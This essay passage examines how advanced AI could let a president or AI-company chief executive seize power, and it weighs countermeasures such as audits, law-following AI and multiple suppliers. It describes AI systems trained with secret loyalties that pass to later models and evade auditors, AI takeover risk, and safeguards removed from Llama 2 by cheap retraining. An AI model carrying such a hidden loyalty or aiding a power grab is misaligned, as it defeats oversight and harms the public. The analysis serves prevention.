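Income from shares could replace some lost wages. About 58 per cent of American households owned some stock in 2022, directly or through funds and pensions. But according to the Federal Reserve, the richest 1 per cent of households own about half of all shares, and the poorer half own about 1 per cent. If AI companies paid out $10 trillion a year and ownership followed the same pattern, households in the poorer half would get about $1,500 each, and those in the top 1 per cent would get nearly $4 million.

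Governments could spread ownership more widely, as Norway did with its oil fund. Even then, shares might bring people income without much say in how companies are run. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all the other shareholders combined.

*AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, also compares AI to oil but proposes giving everyone access to it. Cheap AI could help a tenant contest an eviction or a small newspaper search through a government's contracts. People who could start businesses with AI tools would also have some income that no employer controlled. But a company with a million times more computing power would get more out of the same technology, and it could withdraw access to any model it ran on its own servers.

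New technology has sometimes helped the public against the state. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova (2020) studied the Russian protests of 2011 and found that a 10 per cent rise in a city's users of the social network VK increased the number of protesters by 19 per cent. In 2014, VK's founder, Pavel Durov, lost control of the company and said that allies of President Vladimir Putin had taken it over.

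## How a small group could take power outright, and how likely that is

A coup needs some soldiers who will carry it out and many others who won't stand in the way. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Staff and citizens blocked the doors, the troops were slow to use force, and a commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag the legislators out. Inside, 190 legislators voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave in about six hours after his declaration.

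AI could remove this protection, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They mean AI systems that beat the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, persuasion and planning, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They stress that such systems are far beyond the AI of 2025, and that experts disagree widely about when they will arrive, if they do. Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers*, also thinks states may soon be able to use force without willing soldiers. Ball works on concentration of power at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion.

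### How AI could replace accomplices

An AI system has a singular loyalty if it openly obeys one person or a small group above the law and the institution it serves. Unlike soldiers, whose support a general has to keep earning, such machines would keep whatever loyalty their training gave them. Davidson and colleagues don't expect armies to buy them by default, because many people would check them first. They still worry because heads of state have real authority, which makes it hard to specify when a machine should disobey. In a constitutional crisis, for example, the president and the courts may disagree about what is legal. Someone could also give the machines false reports of events.

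A plotter who gave an AI system a secret loyalty would not have to argue with others about whom it should obey. Davidson and colleagues add that such a system could pass its loyalty on to every system it helped to build. They thought outsiders could easily discover such a loyalty in the AI of 2025. Lamerton and Roger's later experiments suggest that this was too optimistic, at least for auditors who can only question a model.

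A plotter could also have exclusive access to AI that is better than anyone else's. Davidson and colleagues use a forecast that the largest AI company will be able to run about 10²³ computing operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI needed as much computing as a brain to do the same work, the company could run between

10²³ / 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ / 10¹³ = 10 billion

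copies of a human-level worker. Machines can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American works about 1,800, so the copies would equal roughly 5 million to 50 billion people. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide.

At the low end, the company would have a quarter of the world's research workforce, which is formidable but not overwhelming. Davidson and colleagues think the high end is more plausible, because they expect AI to become more efficient than the brain. Either way, to use all its computers for a plot, the company would have to take them away from paying customers, who would notice.

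### A president who won't leave

Before a president could use AI to stay in office after losing an election, the armed forces would have to replace many of their soldiers with machines. The machines would have to work, and the legislature would have to pay for them. Lawmakers could refuse the money, and generals could insist on keeping human units near the capital. But Davidson and colleagues expect fear of a rival power to push both groups towards rapid automation.

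The machines' training must also put the president's orders first, or at least leave it unclear what they should do when he orders something illegal. Demanding this would sound reasonable, since he is the commander-in-chief. Military lawyers, judges and the developer's engineers could object. In one of the report's scenarios, the army is rushing because of an international crisis, and the machines learn to follow both the law and the head of state, with no rule for when the two conflict.

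He would also want AI systems in the civil service, because human officials can refuse orders and leak documents. Some officials might resign in protest, but this would only open more positions for AI systems to fill. The courts could block the plan, but in the scenario they let it proceed under pressure from a popular president.

Then he orders the machines to close the legislature. For the coup to succeed, the machines have to obey and the remaining human forces have to stay in their barracks. He may not need a large force, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other troops did not intervene. Human units could still resist him, and so could machines that a second manufacturer had trained differently.

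Finally, he has to keep power. Strikes would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs, and he could even replace the people who had helped him. But if AI could do only half the country's jobs, a general strike would still hurt him badly, so he would need much more automation to keep power than to take it.

No one has to plan all of this in advance. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible plotter starts out wanting much less power. The early steps are then hard to oppose, because each has an honest justification. A president may also be able to take full control without a coup. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes leaders, elected or not, who use AI surveillance and law enforcement to subdue the opposition until nobody can challenge them.

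### A chief executive with a secret

The head of an AI company has no army and no legal claim to one. The table follows the route through secret loyalty.

| Step | What must go right for the chief executive | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over the company's research | They can do the work, and few people check it | The board and senior engineers |
| The chief executive gets sole use of the best system | Staff accept a justification such as security | The board, staff and regulators |
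| That system makes the next generation secretly loyal | No employee and no other AI system exposes the change | Security staff and outside auditors |
| The armed forces deploy the loyal systems | The systems pass military tests and control many weapons | Military testers and rival suppliers |
| The systems seize control | Enough of them act together, and human forces hold back | Human troops, rivals' AI systems and foreign states |

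The first three steps happen inside the company, where the chief executive has the most control, so Davidson and colleagues consider company leaders the most likely source of secret loyalties. The plan is much weaker at the fourth step, which requires a government to put one company's systems in charge of its weapons.

The chief executive could get around this by using AI to hack into robots that the army already has, or to develop new weapons without human workers who might report it. Hacking would still require an army that relies on robots, and developing weapons would require factories that nobody inspects. Both would also require AI far better than any the government has or could borrow from a rival company.

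### How a lead of months could become decisive

AI developers are usually only months apart, and a lead that short doesn't seem enough to defeat a state. The argument that it could be enough depends on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the work of making better AI.

Suppose a leading developer's AI is at level 1 and its rival's is at level 0.8. Each developer's AI improves at a monthly rate equal to its current level divided by 12. At level 1, that is about 8 per cent a month, and at level 2 it is about 17 per cent. If *A* is the level and *t* is the time in months, then

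dA/dt = A² / 12.

The leader's level at time *t* is therefore 12 / (12 − t), and the rival's is 12 / (15 − t).

| Month | Leader's level | Rival's level | Leader's level divided by rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| 11.5 | 24 | 3.4 | 7 |

The rival reaches every level exactly three months after the leader, but that three-month lead becomes a much larger advantage. For most of the year, an outsider comparing the two would see a close race.

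In the formula, the leader's level becomes infinite in month 12. No real technology can do that, so something has to slow the growth. If a shortage of chips stopped both developers at level 12, the leader would get there in month 11 and the rival in month 14. The leader would then have three months to use its advantage before the rival caught up.

The size of the lead also depends on whether progress speeds up or slows down as AI improves. If both developers kept improving by 8 per cent a month, the leader would stay 1.25 times ahead. If discoveries became harder so quickly that progress slowed, the rival would catch up. For progress to accelerate without more computers, each doubling of research effort has to more than double the efficiency of the software. Nobody knows whether it would. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) estimate about a 60 per cent chance that such a feedback loop would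 squeeze more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would squeeze in more than ten.

A plotter also has to turn better AI into better weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.5-fold a year, better methods were cutting the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, and improvements made after the main training added roughly another factor of three. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 40-fold a year. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow much faster than it ever has.

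If technology advanced at ten times its present speed, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress. An army can still fight with equipment two and a half years older than its enemy's. At a hundred times the present speed, the lead would equal 25 years, and the danger would be much more serious. The paper also predicts slower progress in fields that need expensive or time-consuming experiments, which probably include many kinds of weapons.

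### Signs of a feedback loop in 2026

In November 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that gives career advice, summarised a redacted report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The summary said Anthropic's AI was helping to build its successor "twice as fast as a year ago". This is what the early stages of a feedback loop would look like, but more chips and staff can also speed up research. To show that AI was causing the acceleration, one would have to know how much faster the work went with the same people and computers.

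Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation who used to lead AI safety work for the US government, expects AI progress to become much faster within a year or two. In his lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that AI is starting to automate AI research as it has already automated mathematics. On a podcast that month, he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Christiano mainly fears that AI systems would overthrow the government on their own, but an obedient system with the same abilities could do it for its owner.

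A technical change may also strengthen the loop. James Tillman of Forethought writes in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) that some new models keep improving as they use more computing on a problem, even far beyond the amounts they used in training. A company could therefore use an enormous amount of computing on one important question, such as how to train AI more efficiently, without first training a model on many questions that each need as much. Tillman thinks developers began to master this only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. If he is right, the change helps the companies with the most computers.

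On the other side, the same podcast discussed why revenue growth was slowing if, as METR says, the pace of AI progress had doubled. Revenue is a poor measure of research speed because customers take time to adopt new tools, but the slowdown does suggest that faster progress doesn't immediately produce money and power.

The leading developers also remained close in ability. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter *AI #195* that in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on one broad index of ability and was three points behind on another. This is evidence against one company already being far ahead. It is weaker evidence about the future, because in the worked example the leader is only twice as far along as its rival after nine months and pulls further ahead after that.

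Nobody has a good model of what happens next. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blog post by a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, calls the speed of the loop one of the biggest gaps in its author's understanding. The loop might stop for lack of computing power or become extremely fast. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has done some of the best modelling of this, but according to the post, even its members have little confidence in the results.

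### What the 23 per cent means

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, gives about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Most of this risk comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent, because the company's own government can see it growing too powerful and stop it.

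The 23 per cent assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem. To get the overall probability, one has to multiply it by the chance that both happen. If superintelligence had an 80 per cent chance of arriving and people then had a 50 per cent chance of solving alignment, the result would be

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23 ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 per cent. In many of the other futures, the alternative is not freedom but AI that nobody controls. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover near 50 per cent if companies build AI as fast as they can.

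These numbers are mostly judgement, and their ranges are wide. The post combines its author's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. A political scientist points out in Hegemon's *We're all going to die?* that, without past cases to count, such percentages express a person's confidence, not measured odds like those of a lottery. They can still be useful for comparing routes. The finding that government routes seem more dangerous than company routes is more believable than the exact figure of 23 per cent, because it follows from the checkable fact that governments already have armies.

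The AI Futures Project worries about the same outcome. Its Plan A, a proposal for how the United States should handle AI, begins in a world heading for disaster, where the AI race either kills everyone or leads to "permanent techno-oligarchy", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Plan A is a recommendation rather than a forecast, so it gives no probability of a takeover by a chief executive to compare with the 8 per cent. But the project treats rule by a few technology leaders as one of the two main ways the race could end, which suggests it takes that danger at least as seriously as nonplus does.

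The 23 per cent is close to the 18 per cent that Saeri and colleagues' experts gave for catastrophic harm from power centralisation, but this is a coincidence. Those experts were judging a broader risk over a few years and did not have to assume superintelligence.

### Coups in rich democracies

Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi (1997) found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975. Successful coups mostly happen in countries that mix democracy with autocracy. Anyone who expects a coup in a rich democracy like the United States therefore has to explain why the future would differ from the past.

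Davidson and colleagues reply that this record is the result of human reluctance, which AI would remove. Soldiers often refuse to take part in coups, and in 1973 two senior American officials resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. If rich democracies are stable because most people in them have too much to lose, that restraint would not apply to machines with nothing to lose.

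This is a good reply about an army made up mostly of machines, but no democracy has such an army. Until one does, the historical record remains a reasonable guide. It is also less relevant to the autocracy route in nonplus's estimate, where the ruler already controls the state and needs AI to dominate other countries.

### Companies against states

Governments are far bigger than companies. No company earns as much as 1 per cent of world GDP, whereas the largest national economy accounts for about a quarter, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. Even without better AI, a state can arrest a chief executive, seize a data centre or cut off its electricity.

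By the early nineteenth century, Britain's East India Company controlled much of India with an army of around 200,000 men. But the company conquered foreign states and never took over Britain itself. Parliament tightened its control over the company from 1773, and the British government took over the company's territories in 1858. This history fits nonplus's low estimate for companies acting alone.

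Rose Hadshar, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, takes the company route more seriously. In one of her scenarios, discussed in an 80,000 Hours interview, the executives of a single AI company come to dominate first the United States and then the world after their AI suddenly improves. This works only if the government acts too late, which is possible if events move fast enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that if events had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

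Even so, a government that does not understand what a company's AI can do may notice that the company is building weapons or refusing inspections. A chief executive would probably find it easier to win the president's support than to defeat him. The president could then use the company's AI, and the company could rely on his legal powers, so the state's size would no longer protect the public. This is the second of nonplus's two largest routes.

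### Rivals, robots and factories

Davidson and colleagues agree that the danger is much greater if a single project develops frontier AI. They think a serious risk would remain even with several equal companies, since a head of state could still demand loyal military systems from any of them. A head of state therefore wouldn't need a feedback loop to take power, but a company's chief executive would, unless rival companies failed to look for hidden loyalties or governments refused the rivals' help.

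Theft could also shorten a plotter's lead. Christiano warns that AI companies' security is too weak to stop spies from stealing a very powerful system. Such a theft would be dangerous in most respects, but it would end the plotter's exclusive access to the AI. The thief might be a foreign autocracy, though, and the theft would then help another would-be ruler.

Software can improve in days, but building robots requires factories, metals and power. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 with mass production. They accept that robots need major technical advances before they can match people at every task. They argue that a plotter may not have to build any robots, because he could take over machines the army had already bought. But somebody still has to manufacture those machines, and outsiders can see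 that happening.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists a future in which "not much" happens after someone builds human-level AI. In that future, bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up, and governments cope. Nobody can rule this out, and it fits how most earlier technologies spread.

### From influence to permanent control

In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two writers sceptical of predictions of technological catastrophe argue that people should examine the actual pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind precise-looking odds. For people to be permanently disempowered, according to Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, AI would have to take over important decisions, people would have to lose meaningful influence, and every realistic way of regaining it would have to disappear. Each step needs its own evidence,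 because people who hand decisions to AI may still be able to replace the system or change the rules.

Some critics go further and multiply the steps together. If each of the chief executive's five steps had an even chance and they were independent, the plan would work only 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, of the time. But the steps aren't independent, because very good AI would help with all of them. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the plotter's AI is so superior that each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and a 50 per cent chance that it is not, in which case each step succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Every step still has an even chance on average, but the whole plan now succeeds with probability

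0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30.

A long list of obstacles is therefore less reassuring than it looks if a single advantage could overcome them all. The numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence that such an advantage will exist.

The claim that a takeover would be permanent is the hardest to support. Dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died or his allies turned on him, as Spain's did after Franco's death in 1975. Davidson and colleagues reply that a ruler with loyal AI would not need allies, and that the AI could keep pursuing his goals after he died. They concede that foreign states could prevent permanent rule if he controlled only one country. For his rule to last, the coup would have to happen in a country so far ahead in AI that it could dominate all the others, or he would have to persuade the other powers to leave him alone.

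## How control by a few could be prevented, and at what cost

When only a few people hold powerful AI, governments can watch them more easily and the holders have fewer rivals to race against. But each holder has a better chance of ruling everyone else. Wider access lowers that chance but makes misuse and racing harder to prevent.

Suppose each holder of a dangerous AI system has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with it, through malice or carelessness. If *n* holders act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Suppose also that a sole holder has a 20 per cent chance of seizing power, and that this chance falls to 20/*n* per cent with *n* holders, because they can resist one another.

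| Holders | Chance of catastrophic misuse | Chance that someone seizes power | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 21% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 5% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 1% | 19.2% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.2% | 63.6% |

In this example, four or five holders would be safest. The safest number is roughly √(r/m), where *m* is each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe and *r* is a sole holder's chance of seizing power. Cutting *m* to 0.01 per cent would raise the safest number to about 45. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out racing, which could make every holder less careful as the number of holders grew. Still, the calculation suggests that how widely a system should be shared depends on how dangerous it is.

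Davidson and colleagues also think that who gets access to AI should depend on what it can do. They would give the public AI that is good at planning and political strategy, because it is mostly useful but would be dangerous if only one person had it. They would give hacking abilities first to the people who defend critical systems. They would keep AI that can design weapons secret, but have several government bodies oversee it. Even blocking everyone from using a dangerous ability is risky, because anyone who got around the block would be its only user.

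### Publishing the weights

An open-weight model gives the widest access. Its developer can't take it away from a critic, rewrite its instructions or see what people ask it. Outsiders can also study its parameters, which makes a hidden aim easier to find, though they rarely get the training data.

Once a model is published, nobody can withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous, and users can remove its safeguards. Simon Lermen and colleagues (2023) retrained the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, after which it refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests in their tests.

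Open-weight models have stayed fairly close to the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they were about three months behind on average. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46 on Artificial Analysis's index for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, while the best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. These comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves, so the real lag is probably longer.

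A short lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to repair software before everyone has a tool for attacking it, and it stops closed developers from charging whatever they like. But if AI began to speed up its own development, a three-month lag could give closed developers a decisive lead. The developers of open models could also stop publishing them.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) adds that open models may not spread power much if people need a lot of capital to use or profit from them. Running a free model still takes chips and electricity. Open weights therefore protect people better against a company that censors or cuts off its users than against one that can run far more copies than they can.

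### Could a single careful leader be safer?

80,000 Hours gives the best arguments for concentration, although it isn't convinced by them. A sole developer could take its time over safety tests because no rival would be about to overtake it. Terrorists would find it harder to get AI that could help them make a biological weapon. If one country held all the power, great powers could no longer go to war with one another.

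Such a ruler might govern well. AI could create so much wealth that ordinary people lived better than today's billionaires. Dictators jail their critics partly because they fear losing power, and a ruler who could never lose it would lack that reason. The ruler might also be a decent person who took control reluctantly to end a reckless race.

All of this depends on the ruler's goodwill, which nobody else could enforce. Someone who can't lose power has no practical reason to keep a promise once it becomes inconvenient. 80,000 Hours also thinks people willing to seize power are quite likely to have other bad traits.

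A well-meaning ruler could still make lasting mistakes. If a Victorian government had gained permanent power, it might have locked in Victorian ideas about women and empire, sincerely believing it was right. Voters would have lost the ability to replace a government whose values they had outgrown.

The safety argument is also stronger for a leader who already has no rivals than for one who is trying to get rid of them. If the winner of a race will rule the world, every competitor has more reason to cut corners on safety or attack the others. Regulation and agreements between countries could reduce the same dangers without requiring anyone to win.

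Sharing power may bring most of its benefit without including every person on Earth. Forethought points out that moving from one ruler to a system that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. This is a crude measure of fairness, and the people left out would have good reason to object, but it shows how much worse autocracy is than an imperfect coalition of democracies.

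### Models that refuse

If AI systems replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help with a coup, developers could train the systems to refuse too. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution tells Claude never to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic asks. It tells Claude to consider whether the person gaining power is using a fair process, can still be checked by courts or elections, and is acting openly. The Model Spec, as revised in 2025, rules out using OpenAI's models to conduct mass surveillance or weaken people's participation in civic life.

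These rules would hinder a president who wanted an obedient civil service, or a chief executive who wanted AI researchers to build a secret loyalty into the next model. But the developer writes the rules and can delete them. Anthropic's constitution covers only the company's general-access models and allows specialised models to follow different rules, and armies are among the most likely buyers of specialised models.

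Models also follow written rules less reliably when the rules are unclear. Jifan Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 12 leading models more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between two values. OpenAI's models were much more likely to break OpenAI's specification in scenarios where they disagreed with one another. A constitutional crisis would present many cases where the rules are unclear.

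A plotter could also split the work into parts that look innocent, because lobbying is legal and defenders look for software weaknesses just as attackers do. Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to log how people use their models and to review patterns across many conversations. This would make plots easier to detect, but the records would also give companies a form of power.

To make the rules harder to remove, Davidson and colleagues propose that several people approve any use of a model without safeguards, and that different teams control different stages of training. They also suggest taking a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code calculated from all its parameters. The code would no longer match if anyone later altered a parameter, but it would not reveal a loyalty that someone had put in during training.

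All these measures have to constrain the company's most senior people, who can demand special permissions. The measures also slow researchers down, which gives senior people a defensible reason to abolish them.

### AI that obeys the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, especially when the agents work for governments. They warn against "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their user and willing to break the law. Under their proposal, the law would bind AI agents directly without giving them the rights of a person. A head of state who wanted to send troops against the legislature could then not rely on AI agents alone.

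A government could remove this safeguard by buying other systems, unless a statute prohibited it. The proposal is also untested in practice, and its hardest problem is who decides what the law means. Davidson and colleagues consider three answers:

- The system could follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rule, which would give that person enormous power, since nobody else can be sure what those intentions were.
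- It could follow a committee's rulings, but the committee could then stage a coup by issuing outrageous ones.
- It could interpret the text for itself, and someone might find a loophole that the authors had missed.

Even an AI system that always obeyed the law would not stop a ruler who can change the law. In March 1933, the German parliament voted to let Hitler's government make laws without it. The vote appeared lawful, but the government had arrested or kept out many opposition deputies. An AI system built to follow the law would have had to decide whether the vote was valid.

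A flat ban leaves less room for argument. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so human soldiers would have to handle any domestic uprising. They also want the weapons to have an off-switch that works even if the AI system behaves unexpectedly.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) go further than O'Keefe by treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They want checks and balances among all four. This approach may help lawyers deal with systems that make decisions without much human involvement. But an AI system that obeys its owner is not a separate centre of power, and treating it as one could distract people from the owner.

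### Who checks the companies

Auditors could find a secret loyalty in an AI system before an army or ministry uses it. The experiments with hidden aims suggest that auditors would need more than conversations with the model. Davidson and colleagues say that auditors should ideally also have access to the training code and its history.

Auditors also need to be independent. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, but the true figure was 59 per cent. In an experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their work. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and the factories polluted less.

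Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the team and the auditor, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. It reports that they also aim to have the board committees meet by then.

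The companies choose their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did. The agreed controls also mainly check for models that help with hacking or biological and chemical weapons, or that get into computer systems unexpectedly, so a model that secretly served its owner, as the owner intended, could pass.

President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Companies have a mixed record on such promises. In 2023, President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on whether their public conduct matched those commitments, and the average was 53 per cent. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17 per cent, although some companies may have done more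 than they disclosed.

State laws have more force. Illinois requires safety audits, and California passed laws in autumn 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors, as Crowell & Moring notes. Validation could keep out incompetent or dishonest auditors, but it won't make the rest independent if the companies still choose and pay them. Both states' laws are too new to know how well they work.

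The FRONTIER Act could block further state audit rules, although Lori Trahan's rewrite would allow stronger ones. Lau and colleagues report that the rewrite would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement. At that stage, a chief executive could pass a secret loyalty from one generation of AI to the next. As of 1 December, the rewrite was only a proposal.

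The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and order a company to withdraw one from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can't cancel these powers, but it could lobby to weaken them or avoid them by keeping a model out of Europe. The AI Act also does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not protect Europeans from disloyal military AI.

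In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators may notice things that a company would not put in a report, such as a powerful model that only a few executives can use. However, invited evaluators can lose their access if they displease the company. A law that guaranteed their access and let them report to the legislature would remove some of the pressure to keep the company happy.

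### Several suppliers and equal access

If an army buys all its AI from one company, a disloyal chief executive has to corrupt only one supplier. Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of being secretly disloyal, and a coup needs two-thirds of the army's machines. With one supplier, the chance that the plotter has enough machines is 5 per cent. With three equal and independent suppliers, at least two of them would have to be disloyal to the same plotter. Even if all disloyal suppliers worked together, the chance would be

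3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

The suppliers must also build their systems independently. If all three used the same company's AI to design their weapons, that company could corrupt all of them. A head of state could also demand loyalty from all three at once. Davidson and colleagues would therefore also divide command, so that nobody could give orders to enough machines for a coup without going through other officers.

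Rulers have long divided their forces to protect themselves. Erica De Bruin (2018) compared the security forces of 110 countries and found that coups were less likely to succeed where the ruler had set up armed units to counterbalance the army. But creating a new unit raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year. Because she studied coups against rulers, her findings are of little use in judging whether divided forces protect the public from a ruler.

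Legislatures and courts would also need AI as good as the executive's. Otherwise, a president could use superhuman legal and political advice against opponents who had nothing comparable. Davidson and colleagues want lawmakers from several parties, auditors, and company employees to have the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. If sharing an ability would be too dangerous, these people should at least be able to see how others use it.

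Equal access to a model would not give legislators equal power if the president could run a thousand times as many copies. They would also need their own money to run it. Congress founded the Congressional Budget Office in 1974 so it would not have to rely on the president's figures, and the office still does that job. But in 1995 Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment to save money, so a legislature can give up its expertise without anyone forcing it to.

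### Protecting people who speak up

An employee can expose a plot before an auditor has any reason to look. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies and found that employees exposed 17 per cent of them and auditors exposed 10 per cent. In healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41 per cent of cases.

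AI companies have discouraged staff from speaking up. Until May 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements to threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. A California law passed in 2025 now protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks.

A Utah bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue, but it died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill, plans to bring it back.

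Whistleblowing becomes a weaker safeguard as companies automate, because a chief executive who works only with AI has no colleagues who might talk. Davidson and colleagues suggest having AI systems alert several independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. But these alerts could be false or expose innocent users' private business, and the chief executive might be able to switch them off.

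### Markets, profits and data

Antitrust law can block mergers, break up companies and stop a supplier from shutting out its customers' rivals. This would help keep frontier AI from falling under one company's control. Only legislators, courts and regulators can remove this protection, but they may act too slowly. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, won in August 2024 and got a ruling on remedies in September 2025. In those five years, AI chatbots went from research projects to products with hundreds of millions of users. The judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because chatbots had begun to compete with search.

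Other proposals would share the profits from AI. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI companies sign a promise to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits, such as those above 1 per cent of the world's economic output. A company would probably find this easy to accept now, because it may never have to pay. If world output were $100 trillion and the clause took 20 per cent of profits above $1 trillion, a company with $2 trillion in profits would give away $200 billion, or about $25 for each person on Earth.

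That would matter most to the world's poorest people, and a stricter clause would raise more money. But such a clause would not give anyone a say in what the AI does, and a company powerful enough to earn such profits might be powerful enough to break its promise. OpenAI's history is not encouraging. In 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and promised the rest to its nonprofit. When it restructured in 2025, it abolished the cap but gave the nonprofit a large stake in the company instead.

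Vincent and colleagues want the people whose work trains AI to bargain as a group. Information is cheap to copy, so its price tends to fall towards zero in a competitive market. A journalist who negotiates alone has little power, because an AI company can use other articles instead. The company can then profit from everyone's work because it has the necessary computers and customers.

If most journalists or scientists joined an organisation that bargained for them, it could demand payment from AI companies, reports on how the companies used their work, or limits on what the companies' models may do. Outsiders would then have some control over work that AI developers need. But sellers who agree on a common price may be breaking antitrust law, so Vincent and colleagues ask governments for "safe harbor" rules to protect such groups.

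The case for bargaining over data as a group is mostly theoretical, and recent events both support and weaken it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, after downloading pirated copies. Together, authors got much more than most could have got alone. However, the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which leaves authors with less to bargain over. AI companies also already have much of the existing text. A group might do better with information that they don't have yet, such as new scientific data.

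### A state-run project

Some people want the government to run a single frontier AI project, perhaps with other countries. Such a project could end the race between companies and make it easier to protect dangerous models from spies. Forethought argues that if the first company to build human-level AI could dominate the world, the project should belong to governments, because company boards were never meant to govern people. It also thinks the government would probably step in anyway, and that a rushed project would be worse than a planned one.

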